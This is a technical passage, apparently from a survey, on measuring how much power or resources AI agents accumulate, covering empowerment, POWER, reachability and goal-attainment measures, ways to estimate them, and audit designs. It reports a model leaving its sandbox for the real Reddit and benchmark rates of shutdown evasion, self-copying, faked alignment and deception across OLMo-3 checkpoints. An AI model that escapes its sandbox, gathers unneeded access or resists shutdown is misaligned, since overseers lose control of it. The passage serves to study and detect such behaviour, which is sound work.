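The study's closest test of acquisition is a login. Song and colleagues changed the shop-administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page before it could work. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries. EELMA identified the moment when the agent gained access, without anyone labelling it beforehand. But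 the task required that access, so the rise in empowerment came from meeting the minimum need. Distinguishing need from excess would take a site with a second login that the task doesn't require.

One accidental finding came closer to excess. On the forum tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the sandbox in 40% of its transcripts, usually for the real Reddit, which raised its empowerment even though it did badly at the tasks. An auditor would want to know about these visits, but could not tell from the score alone whether the model wanted wider access or, as seemed to be the case, had confused the copy of the site with the original.

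### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Empowerment counts the outcomes an observer could tell apart, whether or not anyone would want them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead proposes a measure based on goals. Heitzig and Potham designed it to measure human power, as part of an objective that would make an AI system preserve and increase what people can do.

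A goal in their framework is a set of states in which the person would count it as achieved. For each goal g, the capability C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain g if they were pursuing it. It is 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise γ times the expected capability at the next step. It is thus a relative of reachability, computed for a model of how people behave and not for a perfect planner. Individual power adds up the capabilities over all the goals:

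I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. For example, adding an unattainable goal must change nothing, and a person's power in two unrelated situations must be the sum of their power in each. Reliable control must also count for more than unreliable control, so the exponent ζ must be greater than 1. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit. The tosses involve four outcomes, each with probability one half, which gives 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits.

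They recommend ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and someone who must accept one of k outcomes at random has −log₂ k.

Suppose the shops at the market deliver only half the time, and that an agent can place one order before the episode ends. The goals are the four affordable purchases and leaving with nothing. With four spare tokens, each purchase has a capability of ½ and leaving has a capability of 1, so

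I = log₂(1 + 4 × ¼) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

instead of 2.32. The table compares this with empowerment, whose value depends on what happens to the payment when an order fails.

| Agent | Both measures, reliable shops | Goal attainment, shops fail half the time | Empowerment, payment refunded | Empowerment, payment kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prudent | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
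| Misinformed, shopper, hoarder | 2.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.32 |

If a shop refunds the tokens, a failed order looks the same as no order, and empowerment falls to 1 bit as well. The exact match with goal attainment is a coincidence of the failure rate. If shops delivered nine times in ten, four spare tokens would give 2.08 bits of goal attainment and 1.92 bits of empowerment. If a shop keeps the tokens, the number the agent has left identifies the good it tried to buy, so empowerment returns to 2.32 bits even though the agent is no more likely to get any of the goods.

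### Applying a human measure to an AI agent

Heitzig and Potham made some decisions about this formula with people in mind, and scoring an AI agent with it means revisiting them. They wanted the AI system to allow for human mistakes, so they calculate people's capabilities using a model of imperfect choice. Suppose a person chooses among k options, each leading to a different goal, and picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. Power is then greatest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, so the formula discourages an AI system from overwhelming people with too many options.

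This measure can make an error-prone hoarder look less powerful as it gains tokens. With β = 1 and reliable shops, the agent at the gate scores −0.01 bits with three outcomes in reach and −0.29 bits with five. As with POWER, an evaluator should assume perfect play when scoring the holdings, and use the agent's own success rates when scoring what the agent could do with them.

The goals must also be chosen carefully. For people, Heitzig and Potham suggest taking them from what language models have learned about human wishes, and they require every state of the world to satisfy at least one goal. For an AI agent, an evaluator could again use the requests its owners might plausibly make. The scores match those in the table if the list of goals includes every purchase, but the surplus tokens have no value if the list leaves out the shops.

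The original human version can also measure how an agent's gathering affects people. If one of the two sharers of the six tokens in the earlier case is a person and the shops are reliable, the person's power is 1.58 bits when the AI agent takes three tokens and zero when it takes five. But when tokens are unlimited, the person's power stays the same however many the agent takes, so this score would not detect a hoarder that deprives nobody. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related gap. An AI system doing research for people could gain more power than those people do, because only it understands some of the findings, but its objective would count only the people's gain.

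### When influence and attainment come apart

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how the measures relate. They connect them through goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer learns about the goal someone is pursuing by watching what happens. Under stated conditions, four quantities always fall in this order:

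floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

Realised influence is the information that flows from the person's actions to events when they behave as they actually do. In the version of empowerment used here, each action can depend on what has happened so far, whereas Klyubin and colleagues fixed the whole sequence of actions in advance.

The floor comes from a guessing game. An observer sees which goal came true and guesses that it was the one pursued. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the observer's error rate e into a minimum amount of information:

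floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of equally likely, mutually exclusive goals, and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

A five-token agent is in the market where shops fail half the time and refund the payment. It receives one of the five instructions at random and obeys it. It leaves when told to leave and succeeds at half its purchases, so the guess at its goal is right 60% of the time and e = 0.4. The floor is 2.32 − 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.55 bits, the goal revelation and realised influence are both 0.97 bits, and the empowerment is 1 bit. Revelation and realised influence are equal because the agent's goal fixes its behaviour. If the agent still chose between actions at random once it had its goal, some of its influence would reveal nothing about that goal.

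An agent that attains its goals reliably must have a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that any goal is attainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps, and an assistant sets up the controls. Under one arrangement, the person can flip any of seven switches that don't affect the goals, or do nothing, at each step. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but no goal is attainable. Under the other arrangement, the switches do nothing and every goal is attainable. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, so there are only 13 histories and empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement.

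The same thing could happen in an audit of an AI agent. Permission to rename a thousand scratch files would raise the agent's empowerment far more than access to one bank account would, although few people would find the file permission more worrying.

The other counterexample concerns goal revelation. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a control panel delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If the panel is rewired so that each button delivers the other goal, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, they never get what they want. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, because the outcome identifies the button as well as before. The floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0, while empowerment is unchanged. A planner that knew about the rewiring would press the other button and do as well as before, so this failure appears only when an evaluator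 scores the agent's own policy.

To see how much the measures differ in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with random probabilities linking actions to outcomes. Each had 50 states, with eight actions and five possible outcomes in every state. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274.

The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Disagreements of this size matter little for choosing a good state, but more for ranking two agents whose positions are nearly equal.

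The floor rises with individual power, so comparing how empowerment and the floor rank states also indicates how well empowerment agrees with goal attainment. Their rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement between neighbouring measures in the chain weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

The two measures were also unusually likely to agree in these environments. Every outcome was a possible goal for someone, so there were no useless switches, and no panel had its buttons swapped. A computer that an AI agent administers has many settings and files that don't affect anyone's goals, so the two measures could disagree much more often there.

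## Estimating these measures when the environment is too large to enumerate

The gate example has 45 states, counting leftover tokens as part of the outcome and every failure at the gate as one state. A laptop can compute every measure for it almost instantly. The computer that an AI agent administers has more possible states than anyone could list, because each file, setting and open connection multiplies the number. The evaluator may have a model of the dynamics (the probability of each next state), a simulator that can return to a saved state, or only logs of what agents did.

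Some measures are much easier to estimate than others. To count excess holdings, an evaluator needs logs and a rule for the minimum the agent needed. Calculating the prudent reserve also requires the odds the agent faced. Testing the effect of removing holdings requires a simulator that can be reset, and often hundreds of runs per comparison. Reachability, attainable utility and POWER all refer to the best possible policy, which logs don't record, so the evaluator needs either a model of the environment to plan with or a network that has learned what that policy would achieve.

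### What exact calculation costs

A complete reachability table has an entry for every pair of states, so its size grows with the square of the number of states. Four Rooms, a common test grid with 104 squares, has 10,816 pairs, and an environment with a billion states has 10¹⁸. But an evaluator comparing two agents' positions needs only two rows of the table. If the environment is deterministic, a single search outward from each position fills its row. Otherwise, each target state requires solving a separate planning problem.

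Relative reachability is an average over target states, so the evaluator can also estimate it from a sample of targets. The sample may miss the few states that matter. If the hoarder's surplus makes five more states reachable out of a million, a sample of 1,000 targets has about a 0.5% chance of including any of them.

Computing POWER exactly requires solving one planning problem for each sampled reward function, usually by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. Each sweep shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so at γ = 0.95 it takes about 135 sweeps to reduce the error a thousandfold. With four actions per square, Four Rooms needs about 56,000 updates for each reward function, and an environment with a billion states needs 540 billion. Attainable utility takes the same amount of computation for each auxiliary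 reward. The computation for exact empowerment grows fastest with the planning horizon, because an agent with four actions has over a million possible sequences of ten actions.

An evaluator without a model of the environment can try to estimate one from logs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that this works when there are few states, by estimating the transitions for each state and action separately and then calculating in the estimated model. On a working computer, nearly every logged state is new, so separate counts for each state would provide almost no information. For larger problems, the paper uses value functions, which can generalize from one state to similar ones.

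### How many goals to sample

Suppose the evaluator can calculate optimal values exactly and wants to tell the hoarder's POWER of 5/6 from the prudent agent's 3/4, after a fee of 1. With uniform rewards, each sample is the best of n random numbers, and its variance is

n / ((n + 1)² (n + 2))

This is 0.0198 for the hoarder's five outcomes and 0.0375 for the prudent agent's three. The gap between the two scores is 1/12, or 0.083. To bring the standard error of the difference down to a tenth of that, the evaluator needs

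N = (0.0198 + 0.0375) / 0.0083² ≈ 830

independent reward draws for each state.

Using the same draws for both states takes less compute. Value iteration produces the optimal value of every state at once, so one planning run per draw serves both agents. A reward function that happens to put a high value on the shop priced 1 raises both scores, and most of that increase cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference falls to 0.0216, so about 310 draws are enough, which takes about 310 planning runs instead of roughly 1,650.

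Turner proves a general bound on this kind of error for the attainable-utility penalty. With n sampled reward functions whose values lie between b and c, the chance that the normalised average is off by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2nε² / (c − b)²)

The same inequality applies to POWER, because each sample of POWER also lies between b and c. It is conservative, requiring about 26,600 draws for an error within 0.0083 at 95% confidence, while the variance calculated above suggests 1,200. But the required number of draws does not depend on the number of states, so a larger environment does not require more sampled goals.

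Detecting even the 0.0005 gap in POWER between a state that can reach 1,000 final states and one that can reach 2,000 takes only about 500 independently sampled goals, since the best of 1,000 random rewards hardly varies. But every optimal value must then be accurate to well within 0.0005. Most of the computation and error in estimating POWER comes from learning the optimal values rather than from sampling goals.

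### Learning distances from logs

A goal-conditioned value function is a network that takes a state and a goal and predicts how well an agent could get from the state to the goal. It can train on logs without rewards, because the training procedure picks two states from the same recorded trajectory and treats the later one as if it had been the goal.

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, have the network learn a distance d(s, g) from a state s to a goal g, defined so that

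V_g(s) = V_g(g) · e^(−d(s, g))

V_g(s) is the discounted number of visits to g when the agent starts from s. Dividing it by the discounted number of visits when the agent starts at g gives the discount for the time taken to get from s to g, which is how Krakovna and colleagues define reachability. The reachability of g is therefore e^(−d), where d is the distance from s to g. At γ = 0.9, a shop seven steps away has a distance of 0.74 and a reachability of 0.48, as it did at the start of the gate example.

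The distance is a quasimetric, which obeys the triangle inequality but can differ between the two directions. That suits holdings, since an agent can easily spend a token that it can never get back. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a state and action from the log, a later state as the goal, and a waypoint k steps along the same trajectory.
2. Adjust the network so that the reachability of the goal from the starting point approaches γᵏ times its reachability from the waypoint.
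3. Push the distance from each state to that state with any action already chosen towards zero. By the triangle inequality, a state is then at least as close to every goal as any of its actions would make it.

The network's structure enforces the triangle inequality, which lets it join pieces of different trajectories. If one log records an agent getting from A to B and another records one getting from B to C, the network's estimate of the distance from A to C cannot exceed the sum of its estimates for those two parts.

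Zheng, Myers and colleagues tested the method in 18 simulated environments, including mazes that take up to 4,000 steps to cross. In one series of mazes, where the training trajectories were only four metres long, it was the only one of the four methods compared that ever succeeded in the largest maze. In a very large maze with a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 26.5% of the time, but never when the waypoint was always the next step. An earlier method did better at handling objects from camera images.

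To score accumulation, an evaluator would sample target states from the logs and average the gains in e^(−d) over the baseline position. Nobody has established how accurate the distances are for that purpose. A success rate of 26.5% suggests that distant states could look unreachable when a better policy would reach them. The resulting policy is guaranteed only to be at least as good as the one that produced the logs, and only in a small environment with complete data. It may still be much worse than the best policy.

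### One representation for many goals

POWER needs optimal values for arbitrary rewards, not only for reaching a place. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods that train once and can then produce a policy for any reward function without further training. Most build on the successor representation, which records how often a policy will visit each state:

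M(s, s⁺) = expected discounted number of visits to s⁺, starting from s

A policy's value under any reward function is the sum over states of its discounted visits times the reward. For example, at γ = 0.9, a hoarder in the market that buys from the shop priced 4 and stays in that final state makes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to it. If the state's reward is 0.8, those visits contribute 7.2 to the value, and the scaling factor in POWER, (1 − γ)/γ, turns this back into 0.8. If the reward changes to 0.3, the visits stay the same and only the multiplication changes.

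Storing visits for every policy and every pair of states is hopeless in a large environment. The forward-backward method compresses them into two networks, F and B, each of which outputs d numbers:

1. Collect a log of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state.
2. Draw a random task vector z, a list of d numbers that stands for a goal. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
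3. Adjust F and B so that F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) approaches the number of visits π_z will make to s⁺, relative to how common s⁺ is in the log. The training rule is a Bellman equation in which visits from here equal the immediate visit plus γ times the visits from the next state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new task vectors.
5. For a given reward function r, calculate z_r, the average of r(s)B(s) over the logged states. The estimated optimal value of taking action a in state s is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

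The last step works because F does not depend on the state visited. When we multiply visits by rewards and add them up, F comes outside the sum, leaving a sum equal to z_r. The product of F and z_r is therefore the value of the policy π_z, with z = z_r, under the reward r. By construction, that policy always takes the action with the highest value, which is the condition for an optimal policy in the Bellman equation. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proved the result in 2021. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) restates it for any bounded reward, provided the factorisation is exact. An exact factorisation can require as many numbers per state as there are states, so in practice F and B only approximate the visits.

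No published study appears to have estimated POWER this way, so this procedure is a proposal. The evaluator trains F and B once, then draws about 310 reward functions and calculates z_r for each. For each state to be scored, the evaluator takes the maximum of F(s, a, z_r) · z_r over actions, subtracts the current reward, multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ and averages over the draws. Some versions of the method count visits only from the next step onwards, so their values already exclude the current reward and need only be multiplied by 1 − γ. After training, each new reward function requires an average over a sample of logged states and a few network evaluations, however many states the environment has.

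Bagatella and colleagues extend the method to goals that cannot be written as a sum of rewards over visited states, such as spreading visits evenly over all states. Their version learns policies that act partly at random, then searches among them for each goal. Averaging over such goals would go beyond the definition of POWER, but an evaluator could use the extension to test whether holdings also help with tasks such as exploration.

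*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version, which learns only the visits made by the policy that produced the logs. For each reward, it then chooses the action that would be best if the logged policy took over afterwards. Di Ventura and colleagues note that this choice is not guaranteed to be optimal. In the market, the method would still give the right POWER if the logs covered every purchase, because only one decision remains. It would give the wrong POWER for an agent still collecting tokens, because it would evaluate each action as if the agent then behaved like the logged agents.

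### Where learned values go wrong

Poor coverage is the most serious problem for an audit. The prudent agent's logs contain no market visits with four tokens in hand, and the hoarder's logs contain no purchases. A network trained on either set of logs would have to extrapolate to estimate what four tokens can buy. The evaluator needs separate exploratory logs, in which agents start with varying holdings and try every use of them.

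Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance depends on the amount of data by training forward-backward networks for simulated robots, first on full exploration datasets and then on 100,000 transitions sampled from them. Their version, BREEZE, keeps the policy close to actions in the data and uses more expressive networks. The table gives average returns over four tasks per robot, for data from one exploration method.

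| Simulated robot | Original method, full data | Original method, 100,000 transitions | BREEZE, full data | BREEZE, 100,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 661 | 264 | 693 | 525 |
| Four-legged robot | 671 | 176 | 725 | 474 |
| Robot arm | 32 | 7 | 84 | 36 |

The full-data figures come from the best point in each training run, which Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues could find because they knew the test rewards. An evaluator estimating POWER has no such score for picking the best point, so results in practice would probably be worse.

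Returns also overstate how accurately these methods estimate values. A policy performs well if its network ranks the actions correctly, even when the predicted values are wrong, whereas POWER is calculated from the values themselves. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found that the original networks predicted many negative visit counts, which are impossible, and some enormous ones. They attribute the errors partly to a training rule that does little to constrain the scale of the predictions, and partly to actions absent from the data. Because the policy picks the action with the highest predicted value, it tends to choose actions whose values the network has overestimated.

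This bias is larger for agents with more actions. Suppose every action has a true value of 0.5, and the network's estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. The highest estimate averages 0.575 for an agent with three actions and 0.594 for one with five. The agent with five actions therefore appears to have more POWER, even though its extra actions add no value.

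Finite features cause the opposite error. With d numbers per goal, many different reward functions share the same task vector. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that the best policy for a task vector is the one that is optimal for the average of all the rewards that share it. Turner and colleagues' usual examples give each state an independent random reward, which is the hardest kind to compress. With 50 features and 10,000 states, linear compression keeps only 0.5% of the variation in such rewards. An agent planning with the compressed rewards would see nearly equal rewards everywhere, and every position's estimated POWER would drift towards 1/2.

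Ollivier describes other families of rewards. One gives similar rewards to states that tend to follow one another. Another rewards a few randomly chosen states with random weights. The first is easier to compress, but it would tend to give all the shops similar rewards because each is one step from the market. Surplus tokens would then look less useful than they are. The second would seldom include a shop if the log were large. A distribution of goals that the owners might plausibly set would again suit an audit better, provided that the features distinguish those goals.

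Di Ventura and colleagues separate the errors into three parts. Inference error comes from deriving the best policy inexactly from the representation, reward error from features that cannot express the reward, and approximation error from imperfect learning. In Four Rooms, they calculated all three exactly for three methods. Forward-backward representations had no reward error, and their inference error fell as d grew while their approximation error rose. Methods that describe rewards with fixed features had reward error until there were enough features. Total error was similar for all three methods.

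Their bounds also show that small errors can matter in an audit. If a method's features misrepresent a reward by at most δ in any state, this alone can lower the return of its policy by up to 2δ/(1 − γ), or 2δ on POWER's scale. With δ = 0.05, the loss on that scale can reach 0.10, which is more than the gap between the hoarder and the prudent agent.

### Text and software

The robot and maze environments above provide their state as numbers or images. An agent working in a terminal sees the output of its last command but not the files it changed an hour ago. An evaluator who runs the sandbox can record its state directly, for example by listing accounts, permissions, balances and running processes after each step. An evaluator who has only transcripts needs a learned encoding of the text, as in EELMA.

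An older approach avoids the problem by labelling the scenes of a story in advance. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark described in Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), consists of text adventure games in which the player chooses each action from a list. Pan and his collaborators labelled 572,322 scenes, largely with GPT-4. The labels record the wellbeing of everyone involved, the physical, financial and social impact of the player's character, and whether the character committed any of 13 kinds of ethical violation. Scoring another agent then only requires adding up the labels along its path.

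Pan divides power into the resources an agent has and the influence it could have in future. The second part, which he calls prospective power, resembles POWER. The benchmark approximates it by exercised power, the actual impact of the agent's actions. In the 30 test games, an agent trained to maximise the games' rewards was less averse to power than a random agent, and simple interventions such as prompting a language model to behave ethically reduced the harm.

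Exercised power is a poor measure of acquisitiveness because a hoarder that never uses its holdings has no impact. The benchmark also expresses harm as a percentage of the average over 1,000 random playthroughs, which is a poor baseline because a random player is not trying to complete a task. If we scored holdings at the gate this way, the baseline might be an agent that tosses a coin before each token and stops at the first tail. That agent collects 0.97 tokens on average, so the prudent agent would score 310% and the hoarder 516%, and both would look acquisitive.

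Later evaluations use working computers instead of scripted stories, and nobody can label the scenes on a working computer beforehand. SysAdmin uses a judge that reads every transcript, so the amount of judging grows with each run. EELMA needs no labels, but it measures the influence of the agent's own policy. Prospective power, meaning what an agent could do with its holdings if it tried, still appears to lack a tested estimator in software environments.

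### Testing an estimator against exact answers

Four Rooms gives a useful model for checking. Because Di Ventura and colleagues could calculate every quantity there, they could trace each error to the representation. An evaluator would also need to test the effects of limited data, in the following steps:

1. Build a small version of the target environment that keeps its awkward features. For the market, these include purchases that nobody can undo, identical goods in several shops and switches that do nothing. Present the state in the same form as the large environment does, whether as text or as numbers.
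2. Calculate every agent's exact score.
3. Introduce one approximation at a time. Start with exact optimal values and 310 sampled rewards, then compress the exact visits into d features, then train the networks on complete data, and finally train them on logs as sparse as the real ones. The stage at which the error jumps identifies its source.
4. Compare the gaps between agents as well as the scores. If the POWER estimates for the prudent agent and the hoarder are 0.70 and 0.72 where the truth is 0.750 and 0.833, the order is right but three-quarters of the gap has gone. Set the acceptable error in advance and repeat the training with several random seeds.
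5. Enlarge the environment in stages until exact calculation is no longer practical, and record how quickly the error grows.

Some checks are still possible in the full-size environment. With a reward of 1 in every state, POWER must be 1 everywhere. Predicted visits must not be negative, and from any state they must add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If agents can discard tokens, an extra token must never lower an optimal value. The evaluator can also run the learned policy for some of the sampled goals and compare its returns with the predictions. No policy can beat the optimal value, so the average return estimates a lower bound on it. If a prediction is far above the return, either the network overestimated or its policy failed to use options the agent had.

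An estimator that fails on the small version of the environment should not be used on the large one. Even an estimator that passes could fail on the large version, particularly if the logs from the large version omit the most important uses of the holdings.

### Costs compared

The third and fourth columns of the table describe how the cost grows and the largest settings among the studies discussed so far.

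| Measure | Requires | Cost grows with | Largest setting | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess holdings | Logs and a minimum need or reserve | Number of transcripts to judge | SysAdmin, 2,800 tasks on a Linux machine | Wrong minimum, small excesses missed |
| Value of removed holdings | Resettable simulator | Runs per comparison and number of quantities tested | Program repair, 18 tasks at three budget sizes | Noise, unfamiliar states after an edit |
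| Relative reachability, exact | List of states, model of the dynamics | Square of the number of states, for the full table | Gridworlds | Arbitrary choice of which states count as different |
| Reachability from learned distances | Logs with wide coverage | Training data and distance to the goals | Mazes of up to 4,000 steps, for reaching goals only (Zheng, Myers and colleagues) | Distant states seem out of reach |
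| Attainable utility | Auxiliary rewards and a way to learn their values | One learning or planning problem per reward | SafeLife | Auxiliary rewards that ignore holdings |
| POWER, exact | Model of the dynamics, distribution of rewards | One planning problem per sampled reward | Gridworlds | Choice of distribution |
| POWER, forward-backward (proposed) | Exploratory logs, distribution of rewards | One long training run, then little per reward | None for POWER; simulated robots for control (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues) | Overestimated values, rewards blurred by too few features |
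| Empowerment, exact | Outcome probabilities for every action sequence | Exponentially with the number of steps | Random environments with 50 states | Useless distinctions counted as influence |
| Effective empowerment (EELMA) | Transcripts | Amount of text to train on | WebArena's websites | Skill mixed with holdings |
| Exercised power (MACHIAVELLI) | Scripted games with labelled scenes | Number of scenes, once | 572,322 scenes (Pan) | Unused holdings missed, random play as the baseline |

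## Judging a trained agent from the scores

An evaluator needs several measurements to turn a working estimator's output into a verdict such as "this agent gathers more than its task calls for, and a wrong belief does not explain it". The evaluator should settle the first two steps below before seeing any results.

1. Choose one task-relative measure, such as tokens held above the prudent reserve, and one option measure, such as POWER or empowerment.
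2. Fix the reference policies: task-optimal, minimal, random and human.
3. Run the agent in ordinary conditions, then with its beliefs corrected, then with the other uses of its holdings removed, then with both changes.
4. Test what the agent is able to do, and adjust the references to that level of skill.
5. Repeat the runs often enough to put an interval around every figure, including the references.

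### Two measures and four references

Each type of measure misses cases that the other catches. If the shops are closed, the hoarder's spare tokens give it no extra options, so its POWER and empowerment equal the prudent agent's and only the count shows a surplus. A count misses an agent that holds the right number of permissions but has swapped a harmless one for administrator rights.

| Reference policy | Tokens at the gate | Task return | Use |
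|---|---|---|---|
| Task-optimal | 3 | 0.85 | Zero point for excess |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.65 | Shows what holding less would cost the task |
| Random (a coin toss before each token) | 0.97 on average | 0.36 | Floor for measuring skill |
| Human | From an experiment | From an experiment | Shows whether the instructions are clear and what people consider normal |

Excess should not be defined relative to the human reference. In the newsvendor game, people ordered 134 units on average when the best order was 75, so an agent that ordered 59 units too many would have shown no excess against that reference.

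Option measures have no natural zero for excess, so they need the task-optimal reference. When the fee is 1, the hoarder's empowerment after paying is 2.32 bits, whether the fee is hidden or announced. If the fee is hidden, the hoarder's empowerment exceeds the prudent agent's by 0.74 bits. If a notice announces the fee, the prudent agent brings a single token and has no empowerment after paying, so the hoarder's excess is the full 2.32 bits.

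An agent can also score high without excess holdings. Suppose the fee were 1 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3. Bringing five tokens would return 0.75 on average and bringing one would return 0.65, so a prudent agent would bring five. When the fee was 1, it would enter the market with 2.32 bits, the same as the hoarder.

### Four conditions for five agents

The table combines the posted-fee test with the closed-shops test. Each cell gives the number of tokens an agent takes, with that number's distance from the reserve in brackets. In the closed-shops row, agents aren't told the odds of each fee, so the misinformed agent keeps its wrong belief.

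| Condition | Reserve | Minimal | Prudent | Misinformed | Shopper | Hoarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first observed | 3 | 1 (−2) | 3 (0) | 5 (+2) | 5 (+2) | 5 (+2) |
| Fee posted as 1 | 1 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 5 (+4) | 5 (+4) |
| Shops closed | 3 | 1 (−2) | 3 (0) | 5 (+2) | 3 (0) | 5 (+2) |
| Both changes | 1 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 5 (+4) |

Every row contains ties. In the first row, three agents tie with five tokens each, and in the last row, all the agents except the hoarder tie. But each of the five agents has a different pattern of scores down its column.

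The two middle rows would be enough to judge these five agents, but not an agent with two reasons to gather. Suppose an agent misjudges the odds and also wants the good priced at 4. It takes five tokens in the first row, five when the fee is posted, because it wants the good, and five when the shops are closed, to guard against a high fee. These three results match the hoarder's. The agent drops to one token only when the evaluator makes both changes.

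A surplus in the last row is therefore the best evidence of hoarding, provided the agent read the notices and has no use for tokens that the evaluator overlooked. Raising the price then shows how much the surplus is worth to the agent. The evaluator should also make changes that ought to have no effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent coped well with changes to its environment that kept the difficulty constant, but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. An agent at the gate might pick up extra tokens because they look like something to collect. If renaming the tokens removes the surplus, the agent was responding to their name.

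Trained agents often act partly at random, so each cell will hold a distribution. An average of 2.2 tokens in the last row could come from an agent that always takes two or three, or from one that takes one token in 70% of runs and five in the rest. An auditor would probably worry more about the second agent, but couldn't tell the two apart from the average alone.

### Skill and chance

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate what a model can do from how far it uses that ability on a task. Their score is

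GD = (E[R_agent] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

where R is the return and R_best is the return of the best policy available to an agent with the same relevant skills. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its skills, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

To estimate skill, one study tested eight language models on each part of a block-building job separately. In one part, the model had to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, which it could repeat. The study then simulated how well each model would do the whole job if it worked as carefully as it had on the parts. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements when the estimate was only one step in a larger job.

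If all the agents at the gate have full skill, the minimal agent scores 0.59, the prudent agent scores 1, and the three agents with five tokens each score 0.79. Like lost return, this score should be reported with the signed excess, because it falls whether an agent holds too little or too much.

The reserve an agent needs can also depend on its skill. An agent that drops one token in four on the way to the gate should set out with four, so a fifth puts it one token above its own reserve. Adjusting the reserve this way avoids mistaking clumsiness for acquisitiveness, but the clumsy agent still holds the extra token it carries to cover losses. An auditor concerned with what the agent could do with its holdings should report the unadjusted excess as well.

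The reference is also uncertain. At the gate, the third token is worth its cost only if more than 5% of fees are 3. The true figure is 10%, but suppose the evaluator estimates it from 50 recorded fees. About 11% of the time, two or fewer of those fees will be 3, and the evaluator will set the reserve at two and wrongly assign the prudent agent an excess of one. With 200 recorded fees, this error occurs less than 1% of the time. Everitt and colleagues allow for such errors by resampling both the agents' returns and the simulated references when they calculate their intervals.

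### Sixteen checkpoints of OLMo-3

Training can change a tendency more than once before a model is released. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed these changes in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). The model learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests.

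All 16 checkpoints responded to the same 76 written scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, so differences between checkpoints cannot come from differences in the questions. The scenarios cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental behaviour.

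| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference optimisation, before reinforcement learning | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

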